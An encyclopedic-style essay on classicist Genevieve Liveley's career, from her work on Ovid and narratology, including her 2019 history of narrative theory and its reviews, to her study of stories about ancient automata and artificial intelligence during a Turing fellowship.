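# Genevieve Liveley: from Ovid and narrative theory to stories about artificial intelligence

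## Training in Classics and the work on Ovid, to 2011

Genevieve Liveley is Professor of Classics at the University of Bristol. She works on Latin poetry and on narratology, the study of how people build, tell and understand stories. Since January 2023 she has also directed the Research Institute for Sociotechnical Cyber Security, a national body that studies the human side of computer security. Her surname often appears in print as "Lively". The Latinist John Henderson (2009) spelt it that way in his review of *Latin Elegy and Narratology*, which she co-edited, so a search for the correct spelling alone will miss some of what others have written about her.

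Stories connect Liveley's work on Latin poetry to her work on artificial intelligence. In the Jean Golding Institute's *Introducing the University of Bristol's Turing Fellows*, an interview from early 2019, she argued that people's attitudes to AI in society depend on their experience of AI in fiction, which she traced back some 3,000 years to the automata of the ancient world. If that is right, understanding the public argument about AI requires knowing how those stories work, and a classicist trained in narratology is well placed to find out. She drew a comparison with the controversies over immunisation, where a single story can persuade people more than the best data. In the interview, she based her causal claim about fiction and attitudes on "preliminary research" and this comparison.

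Liveley took her BA, MA and PhD at Bristol, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Genevieve Liveley*, and received the doctorate in 1999. She then held a postdoctoral post at Berkeley and lectured at Reading for a year before returning to Bristol in a permanent job. She was still a lecturer in October 2008. An author note at the bookseller Bookpath, recent enough to list her 2011 book, gives her rank as Senior Lecturer. By early 2019 she was Reader, the old British grade just below full professor, and by 2022 she was Professor.

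### Stories, tellings and scripts

Most of Liveley's early work concerns Ovid (43 BC to AD 17), especially his *Metamorphoses*, a Latin epic in fifteen books. The poem contains about 250 tales of transformation, many of them from Greek myth, in which people turn into animals, trees or stones. It starts with the creation of the world and ends in Ovid's own lifetime. In AD 8 the emperor Augustus banished Ovid to Tomis, on the Black Sea, for what Ovid called a poem and a mistake, though he never said what the mistake was.

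Narratologists separate the events of a story, in the order they would have happened, from the telling, which includes who speaks, what comes first, and what the teller dwells on or leaves out. In Ovid's tale of Actaeon, a young man out hunting comes by accident on the goddess Diana as she bathes. She turns him into a stag, and his own hounds kill him. Ovid gives away the ending at the start by mentioning the horns and the hounds full of their master's blood, so the reader knows Actaeon's fate before he does. Years later, in exile, Ovid retold the story in a few lines of his *Tristia* as a parallel to his own case, since he too had seen something by mistake and been punished for it. Liveley (2011), in *Ovid's Metamorphoses*, reads the two passages together. The events are the same in both, but the second telling is part of a plea to an emperor.

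Narratologists also study the expectations readers bring to a story. A schema is any stored pattern of expectation. A frame is the pattern for who and what belongs in a kind of situation, while a script is the pattern for a sequence of events. The terms came into literary study from cognitive psychology and early AI research. A reader of Ovid's time knew the script of a hunt, in which the hounds find the quarry, the huntsmen cheer them on, and the animal dies. Ovid follows this script but puts the hunter Actaeon in the place of the stag, and the huntsmen even shout for him to come and watch. The horror of the scene depends on the reader's knowing how hunts normally go.

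### Chaos theory and the resisting reader

Liveley's doctoral thesis was titled *Re-visions: disordering perspectives of Ovid's Metamorphoses*, and in 2019 she described its subject as chaos theory and ancient narrative. Chaos theory is the mathematics of systems that follow fixed rules but are still unpredictable. *Chaos at 50*, a survey of the field, explains that for most systems, knowing roughly how they start is not enough to know roughly how they will end, although physicists had long assumed it was. Work from the nineteenth century onwards, culminating in a 1963 paper by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, showed that a small uncertainty at the start can grow into a large error later, even without any randomness.

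Other classicists were also applying chaos theory to ancient literature. Newbold (1999), in *Chaos theory in Nonnus' Dionysiaca*, used it to find order in a sprawling, nonlinear Greek epic of late antiquity, and argued that recurring structures such as the spiral and the web hold the poem together. The *Metamorphoses* suits a similar reading. It begins with Chaos, the shapeless mass from which a god sorts the world, and has no single hero or plot after that.

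Three years after her thesis, Liveley published "Cleopatra's Nose, Naso, and the Science of Chaos" in *Greece & Rome*. The French philosopher Pascal had remarked that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, the whole face of the earth would have been different, a stock example of a small cause with an enormous effect. Ovid's family name was Naso, which means "nose", and the pun links him to the part of chaos theory that deals with such causes. His stories contain many of them, such as the wrong turning in a wood that leads to Actaeon's death.

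The other half of the idea, that order and disorder are never far apart, is clearest in the 2011 book, for which Liveley drew on the article. Ovid reached adulthood after the civil wars and knew no political authority but that of Augustus. Critics have often explained his irreverence as the lightness of someone who had never seen the fighting. Liveley agrees but adds that no Roman of the time, including the emperor, could take the peace for granted. She finds the threat of returning chaos both in Augustus' efforts to put his stamp on every part of Roman life and in Ovid's experimental poem.

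The science probably contributes less to these readings than the vocabulary suggests. A poem has no measurable initial state and no equation that determines how it develops, so nobody can check whether the *Metamorphoses* is chaotic in Lorenz's sense. The theory offers an analogy that lets critics treat digression and disorder as part of the design, where an older critic might have seen carelessness, but they still have to justify their readings independently of the theory.

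The thesis also drew on feminist criticism. The university's record of *Re-visions* (1999) lists two keywords, Classics and Feminist, and the hyphen in the title recalls the poet Adrienne Rich, who used "re-vision" to mean looking at old texts with fresh eyes. In the same year Liveley published *Reading Resistance in Ovid's Metamorphoses* (1999), an essay on Pygmalion, the sculptor who carves a woman out of ivory, falls in love with her and sees Venus bring her to life. In Ovid's version the woman has no name and never speaks. A resisting reader rejects the point of view the text offers, here the sculptor's, and considers the woman's.

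Patricia Salzman-Mitchell, later Liveley's co-editor, borrowed the phrase "reading resistance" for an essay on the sea nymph Galatea, whom the Cyclops Polyphemus courts with a long song. She argues that Galatea rejects the Cyclops's picture of her and so becomes a resisting reader inside the poem. Some feminists also doubt the method. In *Why are we still reading Ovid's rapes*, Ranger discusses a modern novel about a woman who tries to become a tree and concludes that no feminist reading of violence in a text is free of compromise. The same worry applies to Pygmalion, because a critic who speaks up for the silent statue is still supplying words for her.

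### Made women and cyborgs

Pygmalion's statue is an artificial woman, and Liveley kept returning to bodies that are made or altered. Her article *Tiresias/Teresa* (2003), whose subtitle calls Tiresias a "man-made-woman", deals with the twenty or so lines in which Ovid tells how the prophet struck a pair of mating snakes, became a woman for seven years, and changed back by striking them again.

Liveley turned to machines in 2006 with a chapter called "Science Fictions and Cyber Myths: or, Do Cyborgs Dream of Dolly the Sheep?" It appeared in *Laughing with Medusa*, a collection on classical myth and feminist thought edited by Vanda Zajko and Miriam Leonard. The title alludes to Philip K. Dick's novel about androids and to the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Liveley started from the work of the American theorist Donna Haraway, who had used the cyborg, part organism and part machine,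 to challenge the idea that a body is wholly natural and has a standard set of parts. Liveley applied this idea to Greek myth. Her examples include hybrids of flesh, such as the Centaurs, and the golden helpers that the smith god Hephaestus has built for himself in the *Iliad*, which are shaped like girls and have minds and voices.

This is classical reception, the study of how later readers, writers and thinkers have used and changed Greek and Roman works, though here a theory from the 1980s also changes what one notices in Homer. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review's notice of *Laughing with Medusa* (2008) praised the collection warmly and called Liveley's contribution idealistic, referring to her hope that cyborg bodies might redraw the boundary between self and other. The description seems fair, because Hephaestus' golden girls exist to hold up a lame god as he walks, and seeing them as revolutionary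 is optimistic.

Liveley's fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, gave her a new audience for an old interest. It began in November 2018, twelve years after this chapter and nearly twenty after the essay on Pygmalion. By then she had also given a lecture for schools on cyborgs and robots in Greek myth, which kept the chapter's title, according to the University of Bristol's *Genevieve Liveley*.

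### From elegy to epic

In these years Liveley wrote two books on Ovid and co-edited a collection of essays on Latin elegy. All three deal with a question of genre. Roman elegy was usually about love and was written in couplets, a line of six metrical feet followed by a line of five. Epic used the six-foot line throughout. Ovid wrote the *Metamorphoses* in the epic metre and nearly all his other surviving work in elegiac couplets.

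*Ovid: Love Songs*, by Liveley (2005), is a short introduction to the elegiac works for readers without Latin. It places them in the context of Augustus' social and political reforms and traces their tensions over gender and sexuality. Throughout, it treats love as a script. In the *Amores* the poet plays the suffering lover, a part set by the genre, and the *Ars Amatoria* teaches that part to others. In the *Heroides*, the women of myth play it in letters to men who are absent or have left them. In the poems from exile Ovid plays it again, with his wife as the distant beloved. "Script" here is closer to its meaning in theatre than in cognitive psychology, but the two meanings are similar, and Liveley later used the same word to describe stories about robots.

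In the book, Liveley championed elegy and, awkwardly, treated the *Metamorphoses* as something of a disappointment. An ancient reader would probably have found it natural to sort Ovid's work by metre, but doing so separates poems that share characters, jokes and a preoccupation with desire.

*Latin Elegy and Narratology* (Liveley and Salzman-Mitchell, 2008) grew out of a conference at Princeton in 2004. Narratologists working on the classics had mostly studied epic, history and the novel, which plainly tell stories. An elegiac collection is harder to read as a story because the lover is shut out, let in, betrayed and shut out again in no clear order. Liveley and Salzman-Mitchell proposed that such poems nonetheless hold many small narratives inside a frame that is not itself a narrative, and that theories of narrative can explain how the pieces work. Their publisher presented the book as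 the first volume devoted entirely to the subject.

Liveley's own chapter is on time in the *Heroides*. Each letter stops a famous story at one moment. Penelope writes to Ulysses without knowing whether he is alive, and Ariadne writes from the beach where Theseus has abandoned her. The reader knows how both stories end. Liveley borrowed the critic Gary Morson's term "paraquel" for a story that runs alongside the known one and could have happened but did not. Several futures are open to Penelope as she writes, and Liveley asks the reader to treat them as open too, "to imagine that all the things which might happen, have happened". The letters change nothing in the myth, since Ulysses comes home whatever his wife writes, and Henderson thought it a vital question whether that matters. Liveley answers that a fixed ending does not remove the uncertainty of the person who has not reached it. A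 similar idea appears in her later work on how people imagine the future.

In a review of *Latin Elegy and Narratology*, Fielding agreed with the editors that elegy's habit of circling back makes it an unconventional kind of narrative rather than something opposed to narrative. But he asked how far the method could go, and why narrative should be assumed to be the basic form of all discourse when elegy might be valuable for exactly the things that do not fit. He also noticed that the contributors gave more pages to Ovid than to all the other elegists together, and wondered whether the method simply favoured the most coherent storyteller among them. The editors gave a simpler explanation, that Ovid's elegiac output is much broader than his predecessors'.

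Fielding's doubt has persisted since the book was published. *Lyric Poetry and Narrativity* (2020), an essay in the journal *Narrative*, criticizes narratologists for extending their field so far that they now treat even lyric poems as stories, and calls for more care in applying their terms. The objection is strongest for poems with few or no events. It applies less to the *Heroides*, because each letter relies on a plot that its readers already know.

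The third book, a student guide published in 2011, returned to the *Metamorphoses* and dropped a division that the first had made. Liveley's argument starts from the poem's opening words, *in nova fert animus*. Taken alone they mean "my spirit impels me to new things", and a Roman who knew Ovid as a love poet would have expected elegiac couplets to follow. But *nova* turns out to describe *corpora*, "bodies", in the next line, and the sentence announces a poem about forms changed into new bodies. In an elegiac couplet, that second line would have five feet, but here it has six, as in epic. The first metamorphosis in the poem is therefore Ovid's own, from elegist to epic poet, and it happens while the reader is still working out the grammar.

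Liveley notes that Ovid speaks of forms changed into new bodies, where one might expect bodies changed into new forms, and she takes this as a hint that only the outside of his poetry has changed. In what she calls "continuity through change", the elegist's interest in love and sex carries on in the epic, and when he reaches Homer's and Virgil's material in the later books, he gives it a comic or erotic turn, as if it had always been like that.

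Part of the argument depends on a single letter. In the text that Liveley prints, the second line ends with *illa*, and Ovid tells the gods that they have transformed his undertaking too, which almost announces the change of genre outright. Claassen (2000), in a review of *Ovidian Transformations*, the collection that contains the Pygmalion essay, quotes the same lines with *illas*, which refers to the shapes in the stories rather than to the poet's work. That reading would remove Liveley's most explicit evidence, but she could still point to the metre, because the second line has six feet either way.

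## The book Narratology, 2019

Most histories of narrative theory start in the twentieth century, either with the Russian Formalists, critics who from about 1915 studied how writers construct literary works, or with the French structuralists of the 1960s. *Narratology and Narrative Theory*, a chapter in a 2016 history of the subject, traces the distinction between a story and its telling back to Aristotle, but defends the usual starting point, arguing that the terms took on their present meaning in France around 1970.

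*Narratology* (Liveley, 2019) starts about 2,300 years earlier. After an introduction, four chapters deal with Plato, Aristotle, Horace and the ancient commentators on Homer and Virgil. In six more, Liveley follows modern theorists from the Formalists to the present and asks what they took from the ancients. She looks for affinities between the two groups and thinks that each becomes clearer beside the other, but she does not argue that modern narratologists merely repeated old ideas.

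In the introduction she argues that a theory takes its shape from the works its author happened to study. Aristotle based his account of poetry on tragedy, and would have written a different one if he had started with Aristophanes' comedies or Sappho's lyrics. Modern narratologists chose Plato and Aristotle, and would have developed a different theory if they had begun with Roman rhetoric. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible. It also gives the history a practical use, because if Plato and Aristotle shaped the modern theory, a misreading of either may have become part of it.

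### Plato's three kinds of narration

Liveley's best example concerns two Greek words, *diegesis* and *mimesis*. In Book 3 of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates is discussing which stories the future guardians of an ideal city should hear. After dealing with the content of stories (*logos*), he turns to how they are told (*lexis*). He describes all poetry as a narration (*diegesis*) of past, present or future events. This narration may be plain, work through imitation (*mimesis*), or combine the two. His listener does not follow, so Socrates gives an example from the opening of the *Iliad*.

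Chryses, a priest of Apollo, comes to the Greek camp with a ransom for his daughter, whom King Agamemnon is holding. Homer reports the arrival in his own voice, then gives the priest's plea in direct speech, as if he himself were Chryses. He does the same with Agamemnon's refusal and the priest's prayer for revenge. Socrates retells the scene without speaking as anyone else, and Plato has him drop the metre because he is "no poet". In this version, Agamemnon orders the priest to leave and says that the girl will grow old with him in Argos before he lets her go. Chryses is frightened and leaves in silence. Outside the camp, he prays to Apollo, reminds him of past temples and sacrifices, and asks the god to avenge his tears by shooting arrows at the Greeks.

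This is plain narration. Socrates then describes the opposite procedure, cutting the poet's words between the speeches and leaving only the exchange. The result tells the same story in the form of a tragedy, which is narration through mimesis. Homer's own text is the mixed kind.

The retelling keeps nearly all the events but drops some of Homer's detail, such as Agamemnon telling the father that his daughter will work at the loom and share the king's bed. The main loss is the experience of hearing a king humiliate an old man. Socrates wants that loss because he believes that people who speak as many different characters take on those characters' states of mind and damage the unity of their own souls.

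Modern theorists commonly translate diegesis as "telling", where a narrator reports what happened, and mimesis as "showing", where the scene plays out in front of the reader. Liveley objects that diegesis in Plato means narrating in general, so Chryses' speech is diegesis too. Halliwell reads the passage the same way in *Diegesis – Mimesis*, suggesting that Socrates is contrasting two ways of telling, one in the narrator's voice and one in the characters' voices. The difference affects what narratologists study, because the modern division excludes plays from narrative, while Plato's Socrates counts a play as a narrative without the narrator's linking words.

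Modern theorists misread Plato, but some ancient readers had already made part of the same mistake. According to Halliwell, most ancient critics after Aristotle narrowed diegesis to the narrator's own voice, although they usually kept the mixed kind as a third category. Plutarch mentions a scheme that sorts Plato's dialogues into only two groups, narrated and dramatic. Liveley suggests that Horace may have been the first critic to reduce Plato's scheme to showing and telling.

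Liveley also doubts that the scheme is Plato's own theory. Socrates is a character in a dialogue, and he narrates the whole *Republic*, doing all the voices, which is the practice he warns against. She therefore calls Plato's dialogues "something of a false start" for narratology. Her caution has further support, because the threefold scheme appears nowhere else in Plato's writings, as Halliwell points out, and because it takes no account of a narrator like Socrates, who appears in his own story.

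### Aristotle, Horace and the commentators

The longest chapter in the book is on Aristotle. He keeps Plato's distinction between a story and its telling, but makes the emotional effect that Socrates fears the goal (*telos*) of narrative. In tragedy this effect is pity and fear, together with *katharsis*, a cleansing or release of such emotions. Scholars still dispute the exact meaning of *katharsis*. Aristotle judges character, style and above all plot (*muthos*) by how well they produce this effect. He prefers events that surprise the audience yet follow from one another, because these arouse the most pity and fear.

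Liveley therefore describes the *Poetics* as a broadly rhetorical theory, concerned with how the telling of a story affects its audience. This corrects the common picture of Aristotle as a theorist of structure alone. Feddern (2021) gives her reading some independent support in *Elemente der antiken Erzähltheorie*, a survey of ancient ideas about narrative. He finds that ancient writers paid more attention to audiences than modern theorists, especially Gérard Genette, the French structuralist whose vocabulary most narratologists now use.

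Liveley argues that Horace probably never read Aristotle's *Poetics*, although many scholars have seen his *Ars Poetica*, a verse letter of advice on writing, as a response to it. She finds little evidence that the *Poetics* had much influence in antiquity, and Horace leaves out some of its fundamental ideas. His advice on arranging material is closer to Latin works on rhetoric, such as the *Rhetorica ad Herennium* and Cicero's *De inventione*, and his belief that poets should teach people how to live is closer to Plato's Socrates. The argument depends partly on missing evidence, and Horace could have learned Aristotle's ideas secondhand. Still, if Liveley is right, there was no continuous tradition from Aristotle through Rome to modern Europe.

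Her last chapter on antiquity is about critics of particular poems. The scholiasts wrote explanatory notes on Homer that survive in the margins of manuscripts, and Servius wrote a commentary on Virgil around AD 400. Liveley shows that the scholiasts distinguished the shared body of myth from the plot a poet makes out of it. They took many of their technical terms from teachers of rhetoric and asked how a passage would affect its audience. Servius, influenced by Plato and Horace, was especially interested in who is speaking in the *Aeneid*.

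### From the Formalists to the present

The modern chapters are most convincing where Liveley can show how an ancient text reached a modern reader. The Russian Formalists called a story's events the *fabula* and the writer's arrangement of them the *syuzhet*. Liveley argues that Viktor Shklovsky, Boris Tomashevsky, Vladimir Propp and others adapted this distinction from the *Poetics*, along with its priority of plot and its interest in how audiences process a story.

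Part of her evidence is Vladimir Appelrot's Russian translation of the *Poetics*. The Greek word *muthos* can mean a traditional tale or the plot a poet constructs, so a translator has to choose a Russian word for it, and a critic who relies on the translation inherits the choice. Liveley's observations on Appelrot give the Formalist chapter firmer evidence than a resemblance between ideas. Liotsakis (2020), reviewing the book for the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, found them "eye-opening".

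The next group, Ronald Crane, Wayne Booth and their successors in the Chicago school, openly acknowledged their debt to Aristotle and were known as neo-Aristotelians. Liveley thinks the most valuable thing they inherited was his method of starting from existing works and reasoning back to the principles behind them. She claims only "broad Aristotelian affinities" for the novelist Henry James and the critic Percy Lubbock, who come next, and argues that they helped create an audience for ancient theory.

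Roland Barthes divided the units of a narrative into nuclei, which determine the course of the plot, and catalyses, which can change without affecting it. In the chapter on structuralism, Liveley traces this distinction to Aristotle's two types of story, *katholou* (general) and *idion* (particular). She thinks the idea reached Barthes through Tomashevsky, who separated the motifs a story needs from those it could lose, and Propp, who reduced Russian folktales to a series of basic functions.

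Aristotle gives an example of such a reduction in the *Poetics*, where he summarizes the plot of the *Odyssey*. A man has been away for many years, alone and watched by the sea god Poseidon. At home, suitors are wasting his property and plotting to kill his son. He returns, reveals himself and destroys his enemies. Aristotle considers only this "proper" to the poem and calls the rest episode.

Aristotle's distinction resembles Barthes's, but the two don't match exactly. Aristotle's summary omits the Cyclops, so the blinding of the Cyclops must be an episode. Barthes would have to count it as a nucleus, because it is why Poseidon hates Odysseus and later events depend on it. Barthes could still have received the idea from Aristotle through the Russians, since Liveley expects each generation of readers to change what it takes over.

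In the same chapter, Liveley returns to diegesis and divides her discussion of Genette into five parts, most of which cover different senses of the word. One sense, from film theory, is the world in which a story takes place. Genette's terms for narrators include "homodiegetic", for one who takes part in the story, and "heterodiegetic", for one who does not. Liveley connects this classification with Plato's pair of terms, although Socrates was classifying ways of speaking, not types of narrator.

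The last two chapters follow narratologists who looked beyond the structure of texts. Seymour Chatman, Susan Lanser and Peter Brooks were among those who took up film, the social setting of a story or the gender of its teller. Liveley sees their interest in other media as a rediscovery of Aristotle, whose theory of representation also covered more than one art. Monika Fludernik and David Herman then asked how readers use real-world experience to make sense of stories. In Liveley's view, they reopened the ancient argument about how stories affect people. Their branch of narratology is the closest to her later work on imagined futures.

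### The reviews

Liotsakis considered the book the first systematic study of how narratologists have received ancient theory, and called it "a landmark in its field". He thought the structuralist chapter was among the most impressive. Eva von Contzen, reviewing it for *The Classical Review*, also called it important. She hoped it would start a debate between mainstream narratologists and specialists in earlier periods or non-Western cultures, and so help explain when and why narrative practices arose. J. J. Donahue recommended it in *CHOICE*.

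Liotsakis's most important criticism for the main thesis concerns the scholia. Liveley notices that some scholiasts had already replaced Plato's three kinds of narration with the pair diegesis and mimesis, but she never compares them with the modern theorists who did the same. Liotsakis thinks the scholia may have influenced how those theorists read Plato. If so, the modern mistake is itself a case of classical reception, the kind of connection Liveley was looking for. Liotsakis also finds the treatment of terminology too brief, with so many references to another scholar's study that the argument is hard to follow.

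Liotsakis also objects that Liveley leaves out Aristophanes' *Frogs*, a comedy of 405 BC in which the dead tragedians Aeschylus and Euripides attack each other's plays. The omission is awkward in a history meant to correct others for starting too late, but it does little damage to the thesis, since an earlier beginning would only extend it. He also calls some of the comparisons with James and Lubbock far-fetched. This weakens one stage of the history, though Liveley had made only modest claims for it.

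Liotsakis's other objections concern side issues. Liveley suggests that Aristotle followed his own rules as a storyteller in *On Poets*, a lost work. Her evidence is a life of Homer that editors have reconstructed from a text falsely attributed to Plutarch. Liotsakis considers this too doubtful to support the conclusion and asks why she did not use the *Athenian Constitution*. He also denies that Plato's use of dialogue shows that his criticism of mimesis was insincere. He says that testing this would require comparing each dialogue with the rules in the *Republic*. He is right to ask for better evidence on both points, but the history of narratology does not depend on either, because later theorists responded to the *Republic* and the *Poetics* regardless of how Plato and Aristotle wrote elsewhere.

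### Grethlein and the limits of modern categories

In *Narratology and Classics*, the opening chapter of a book on Greek texts and modern narrative theory, Jonas Grethlein (2023), a Hellenist at Heidelberg, raises a problem that the reviewers did not mention, which is that narratologists developed their categories mainly from modern realist novels. Genette, for example, based his on Proust. Grethlein accepts that the categories can be useful. Irene de Jong used them to argue that when Priam kisses the "man-slaughtering" hands of Achilles in the *Iliad*, the adjective reflects Priam's view, although generations of scholars had called the poem objective. But such categories mostly reveal what ancient and modern stories have in common. Grethlein thinks that classicists have been too pleased to find modern techniques already in Homer, and have neglected what makes ancient narrative different.

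Grethlein finds Liveley's book illuminating on how ancient ideas survive and change in modern theory. He also credits her with discussing one author at a time, which avoids assuming that there was a single ancient theory. But he criticises her history as teleological. He argues that it leads towards modern narratology and so favours the ancient ideas that later theorists used over those that mattered in their own time but left little trace. The book's form gives him some support, since every chapter after the introduction begins with a section headed *Arche* and ends with one headed *Teleute*, Aristotle's words for the beginning and end of a plot. But Liveley insists that narratology would have developed differently if its founding texts had been different, so she can hardly think its outcome was inevitable. Grethlein's criticism applies more to her selection of material than to her view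 of history.

The narrator is a good test of the disagreement. Modern theorists separate the narrator from the author, but ancient critics did not, and Feddern calls ancient theory a narratology without a narrator. Grethlein argues that ancient readers often heard the author even in the speech of characters. *Ein Dialog mit Fallstricken* (Bär, 2025), a review of Grethlein's book, describes two of his examples. Augustine wrote that Apuleius turned into a donkey, though in Apuleius' novel this happens to the narrator, Lucius. Ancient writers also attributed to Euripides a famous line that his character Hippolytus speaks, about swearing with the tongue and not the heart.

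On this view, ancient readers imagined an author impersonating characters, where modern readers see separate levels of narration. Socrates describes Homer this way when he says that Homer speaks as if he were Chryses. Grethlein's account supports Liveley's correction of "telling" and "showing", because the poet uses his own voice for both narration and speech. It also makes the connection between Plato and Genette harder to maintain, since Genette's classification starts from the narrator, a concept the ancient critics did not have.

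Bär finds Grethlein's argument about the missing narrator persuasive, but thinks he is too ready to assume that a question did not matter because the scholia don't discuss it. In one of the cases they discuss, Achilles is singing when ambassadors arrive at his tent, and the scholiasts ask why a hero would sing. Grethlein thinks the scholiasts were interested in Achilles' moral character and had little concern for his thoughts. Bär replies that anyone who asks why Achilles is singing is already trying to work out what he is thinking.

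In *Ancient and Modern Views on Narrative*, Baldwin (2024) considers the argument clear and well supported, but warns that much of the evidence comes from ancient critics and philosophers, whose theories may not match what poets did. The warning also applies to Liveley's chapters on antiquity. Feddern notes that no ancient treatise was devoted to narrative theory. The relevant remarks are scattered through works on rhetoric, poetry, philosophy and history, so a modern scholar needs some prior idea of narrative to decide which ones to collect.

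## Ancient automata and the Turing fellowship, 2016 to 2021

Before *Narratology* came out, Liveley was also trying to get classics into more state schools. In 2017 the number of pupils taking a classical subject at GCSE, the exams that most pupils in England and Wales sit at sixteen, fell to a record low of 14,480. With a grant from the charity Classics for All, she launched a regional hub that worked with 105 state schools in the South West and Wales between 2016 and 2020. The hub trained teachers who were not classicists, supplied materials and helped schools apply for funding, which 67 received. From December 2017 she and six partner schools also developed "Science of Stories", classroom resources that use myths to explain scientific ideas. More than 600 schools across the country received these resources.

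In a case study of this work, *AI in Antiquity and the Science of Stories*, the University of Bristol credits Liveley with a 6.6% rise in GCSE entries in classical subjects across the UK between 2016 and 2020, while the number of 16-year-olds grew by only 0.8%. This is hard to believe, because the hub covered only one English region and Wales. A 6.6% rise means at least 950 extra entries. The university counts 15 schools that introduced a new classical subject at GCSE or AS level, so each would have needed more than sixty candidates to account for the rise. Schools elsewhere may have added some entries after using the resources, but the university gives no figures for them. A-level entries fell by 27.4% over the same years. The local results are more convincing. More than 4,000 pupils a year now study some classics at 75 state schools in the region that previously offered none.

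### The fellowship and its database

The Turing fellowship was one of thirty that Bristol received through its partnership with the Alan Turing Institute. Liveley proposed to study 3,000 years of stories about robots and AI. She wanted to find out which kinds people have liked and disliked, and which scripts and frames they carry over from those stories when they deal with real machines. She hoped designers could use the results to fit AI services to people's needs. She also told the Jean Golding Institute that she wanted to develop practical tools that government agencies could use to anticipate the risks of AI.

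The plan involved more computing than her earlier work. She would test whether digital methods could analyse the form of stories on a large scale and across long periods, and build the first open, searchable database of AI in the Western canon. Such a database would have helped other scholars check one of her main claims, that modern stories about robots repeat very old patterns. Close reading can reveal striking parallels between Homer and a modern film, but it cannot easily show how common a pattern was in the centuries between them, or how many stories lack it.

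The database does not seem to have appeared. Bristol lists no such database among Liveley's projects and recent publications, and her publications on the subject are articles and book chapters.

The dates of the fellowship are also unclear. The case study gives them as 2018 to 2021. The University of Bristol's research portal lists a first fellowship that ran until September 2023 and a second that began in March 2024, with no end date. Liveley's staff profile called her a Turing Fellow in July 2025, and the portal still did in April 2026. In October 2026, the university counted only two fellows on its page *Current Turing Fellows*. By November, it had removed the title from her profile and added a new post, Associate Pro Vice-Chancellor for Enterprise and Innovation. She is probably no longer a Fellow, though someone could have dropped the title to shorten her biography.

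### The Royal Society report

Six months before the fellowship began, Liveley spoke at a workshop called "How do we talk about AI?" It was the last of four that the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, held with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. More than 150 people took part in the series.

The organisers published their conclusions in late 2018 as the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. They used "AI narratives" to mean any portrayal, factual or fictional, of machines that people have regarded as intelligent. They found that such narratives in the English-speaking West concentrate on machines with human bodies and tend towards either utopia or disaster. They feared this would distort public debate. People who worry about a robot uprising may pay less attention to biased decisions by existing software,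 and governments may regulate the wrong things.

Liveley singled out the report, then a recent publication, in her 2019 interview, but its evidence about the effects of stories was limited. Much of that evidence came from discussion at the workshops, including the experiences of people who had been through the public arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change. The organisers called for more research, including a large survey on how science fiction influences AI researchers.

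The workshops also led to a book, *AI Narratives* (2020), edited by Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon. Its first chapter is *Homer's Intelligent Machines*, which Liveley wrote with Sam Thomas.

### Tools, servants and slaves

Liveley and Thomas arrange the machines in the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* on a scale from weak to strong AI. In philosophy, a weak AI performs tasks that seem to need intelligence, while a strong one has a mind. Simple devices are at the bottom of the scale, such as the gates of Olympus, which open by themselves, and Hephaestus' bellows, which pump themselves.

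The tripods in Book 18 of the *Iliad* rank a little higher. Hephaestus is making twenty of these three-legged stands and has put golden wheels under them so that they can roll to the assembly of the gods and back to his house. Homer calls them *automatoi*, "self-acting". In *Did Homer invent AI?*, a 2020 article for the Hellenic Society's magazine *Argo*, Liveley points out how much practical detail he includes. Hephaestus still has to attach the handles and is cutting the rivets for them. She contrasts this with later Greek writers, who imagined a table that comes when called and a cup that washes itself, but as jokes, with little interest in how anyone would make them. The contrast is a good one, but Homer's detail is all about metalwork, and he doesn't explain what makes the tripods move or how they find their way.

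Hephaestus' golden attendants are at the top of the scale. Liveley had already discussed them in her 2006 chapter on cyborgs. She and Thomas regard them as Homer's strongest "embodied AI", but the attendants exist only to help their master. Liveley and Thomas conclude that the Greeks already thought of intelligent machines as "artificial slaves", ranking above a tool such as an oar and below a human being.

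Homer's vocabulary supports them. His word for the attendants, *amphipoloi*, is also his ordinary word for the maids who wait on Penelope. Aristotle made the connection with slavery explicit in the *Politics*, in a passage that David Lloyd Dusenbury quotes in *Did Homer dream of androids?* (Engelsberg Ideas). Aristotle reasons there that masters would need no slaves if every tool could do its own work, and gives the tripods as his example. Cuomo (2026), in *Futures Past*, a review of three recent books on ancient technology, also finds the evidence for linking automata with slaves quite strong, although one of the scholars she reviews is reluctant to do so. She adds that Aristotle treated slaves as instruments but could not deny that they had souls, and knew that an owner could free them or become a slave himself. Nobody in Homer frees a golden attendant, so "slave" describes these figures'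 work better than their legal position.

### The ships of the Phaeacians

Liveley's most detailed example is the fleet of the Phaeacians, a people of expert sailors, in Book 8 of the *Odyssey*. Odysseus is their guest and has not yet told them who he is. King Alcinous asks him to name his country, people and city so that the ships, which steer with their minds, can take him there. He explains that the ships have no pilots or steering oars. They know the thoughts of men and every city and fertile land, and they cross the sea at great speed, hidden in mist, with no fear of damage or wreck.

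Liveley treats the king's question as data entry, like typing an address into a satnav. The ships have *phrenes*, Homer's word for the part of a person that thinks. Since the ship has no pilot and Odysseus will be asleep on this voyage, its *phrenes* replace both men's minds. Once the ship has a destination, it can plan a route and avoid obstacles without help, but it never chooses the destination itself. In the chapter, Liveley and Thomas say that the ships' independence is "limited by their human programmers and users". In the article, Liveley concludes that they have "a kind of artificial intelligence".

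She then compares the ships with Homer's people, whose *phrenes* also receive their contents from outside. Gods put plans into them and watch the results. The singer Phemius says both that he taught himself and that a god planted songs in his mind. This is the best part of her argument, because it depends on how Homer uses the word *phrenes* and not on any comparison with computers.

Her last step is more speculative. Earlier in Book 8 (the article has Book 7 by mistake), Alcinous orders his men to prepare a ship that has never sailed and to choose fifty-two of the best young men to row it. Liveley suggests that the new ship's mind will be clear because it has no experience, and that the crew will include no experienced sailors with their own ideas and no slaves who might mutiny. She hears "a hint of anxiety" in these strict orders and asks whether Homer anticipated modern fears about controlling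 driverless vehicles.

Homer's text offers little support for her reading. A generous king would offer an honoured guest a new ship and a picked crew anyway. Homer describes the rowers as those who have been the best up to now, so Alcinous wants men who have already proved themselves. And if Phaeacian ships know every city on earth, it isn't clear that the new ship's mind is empty.

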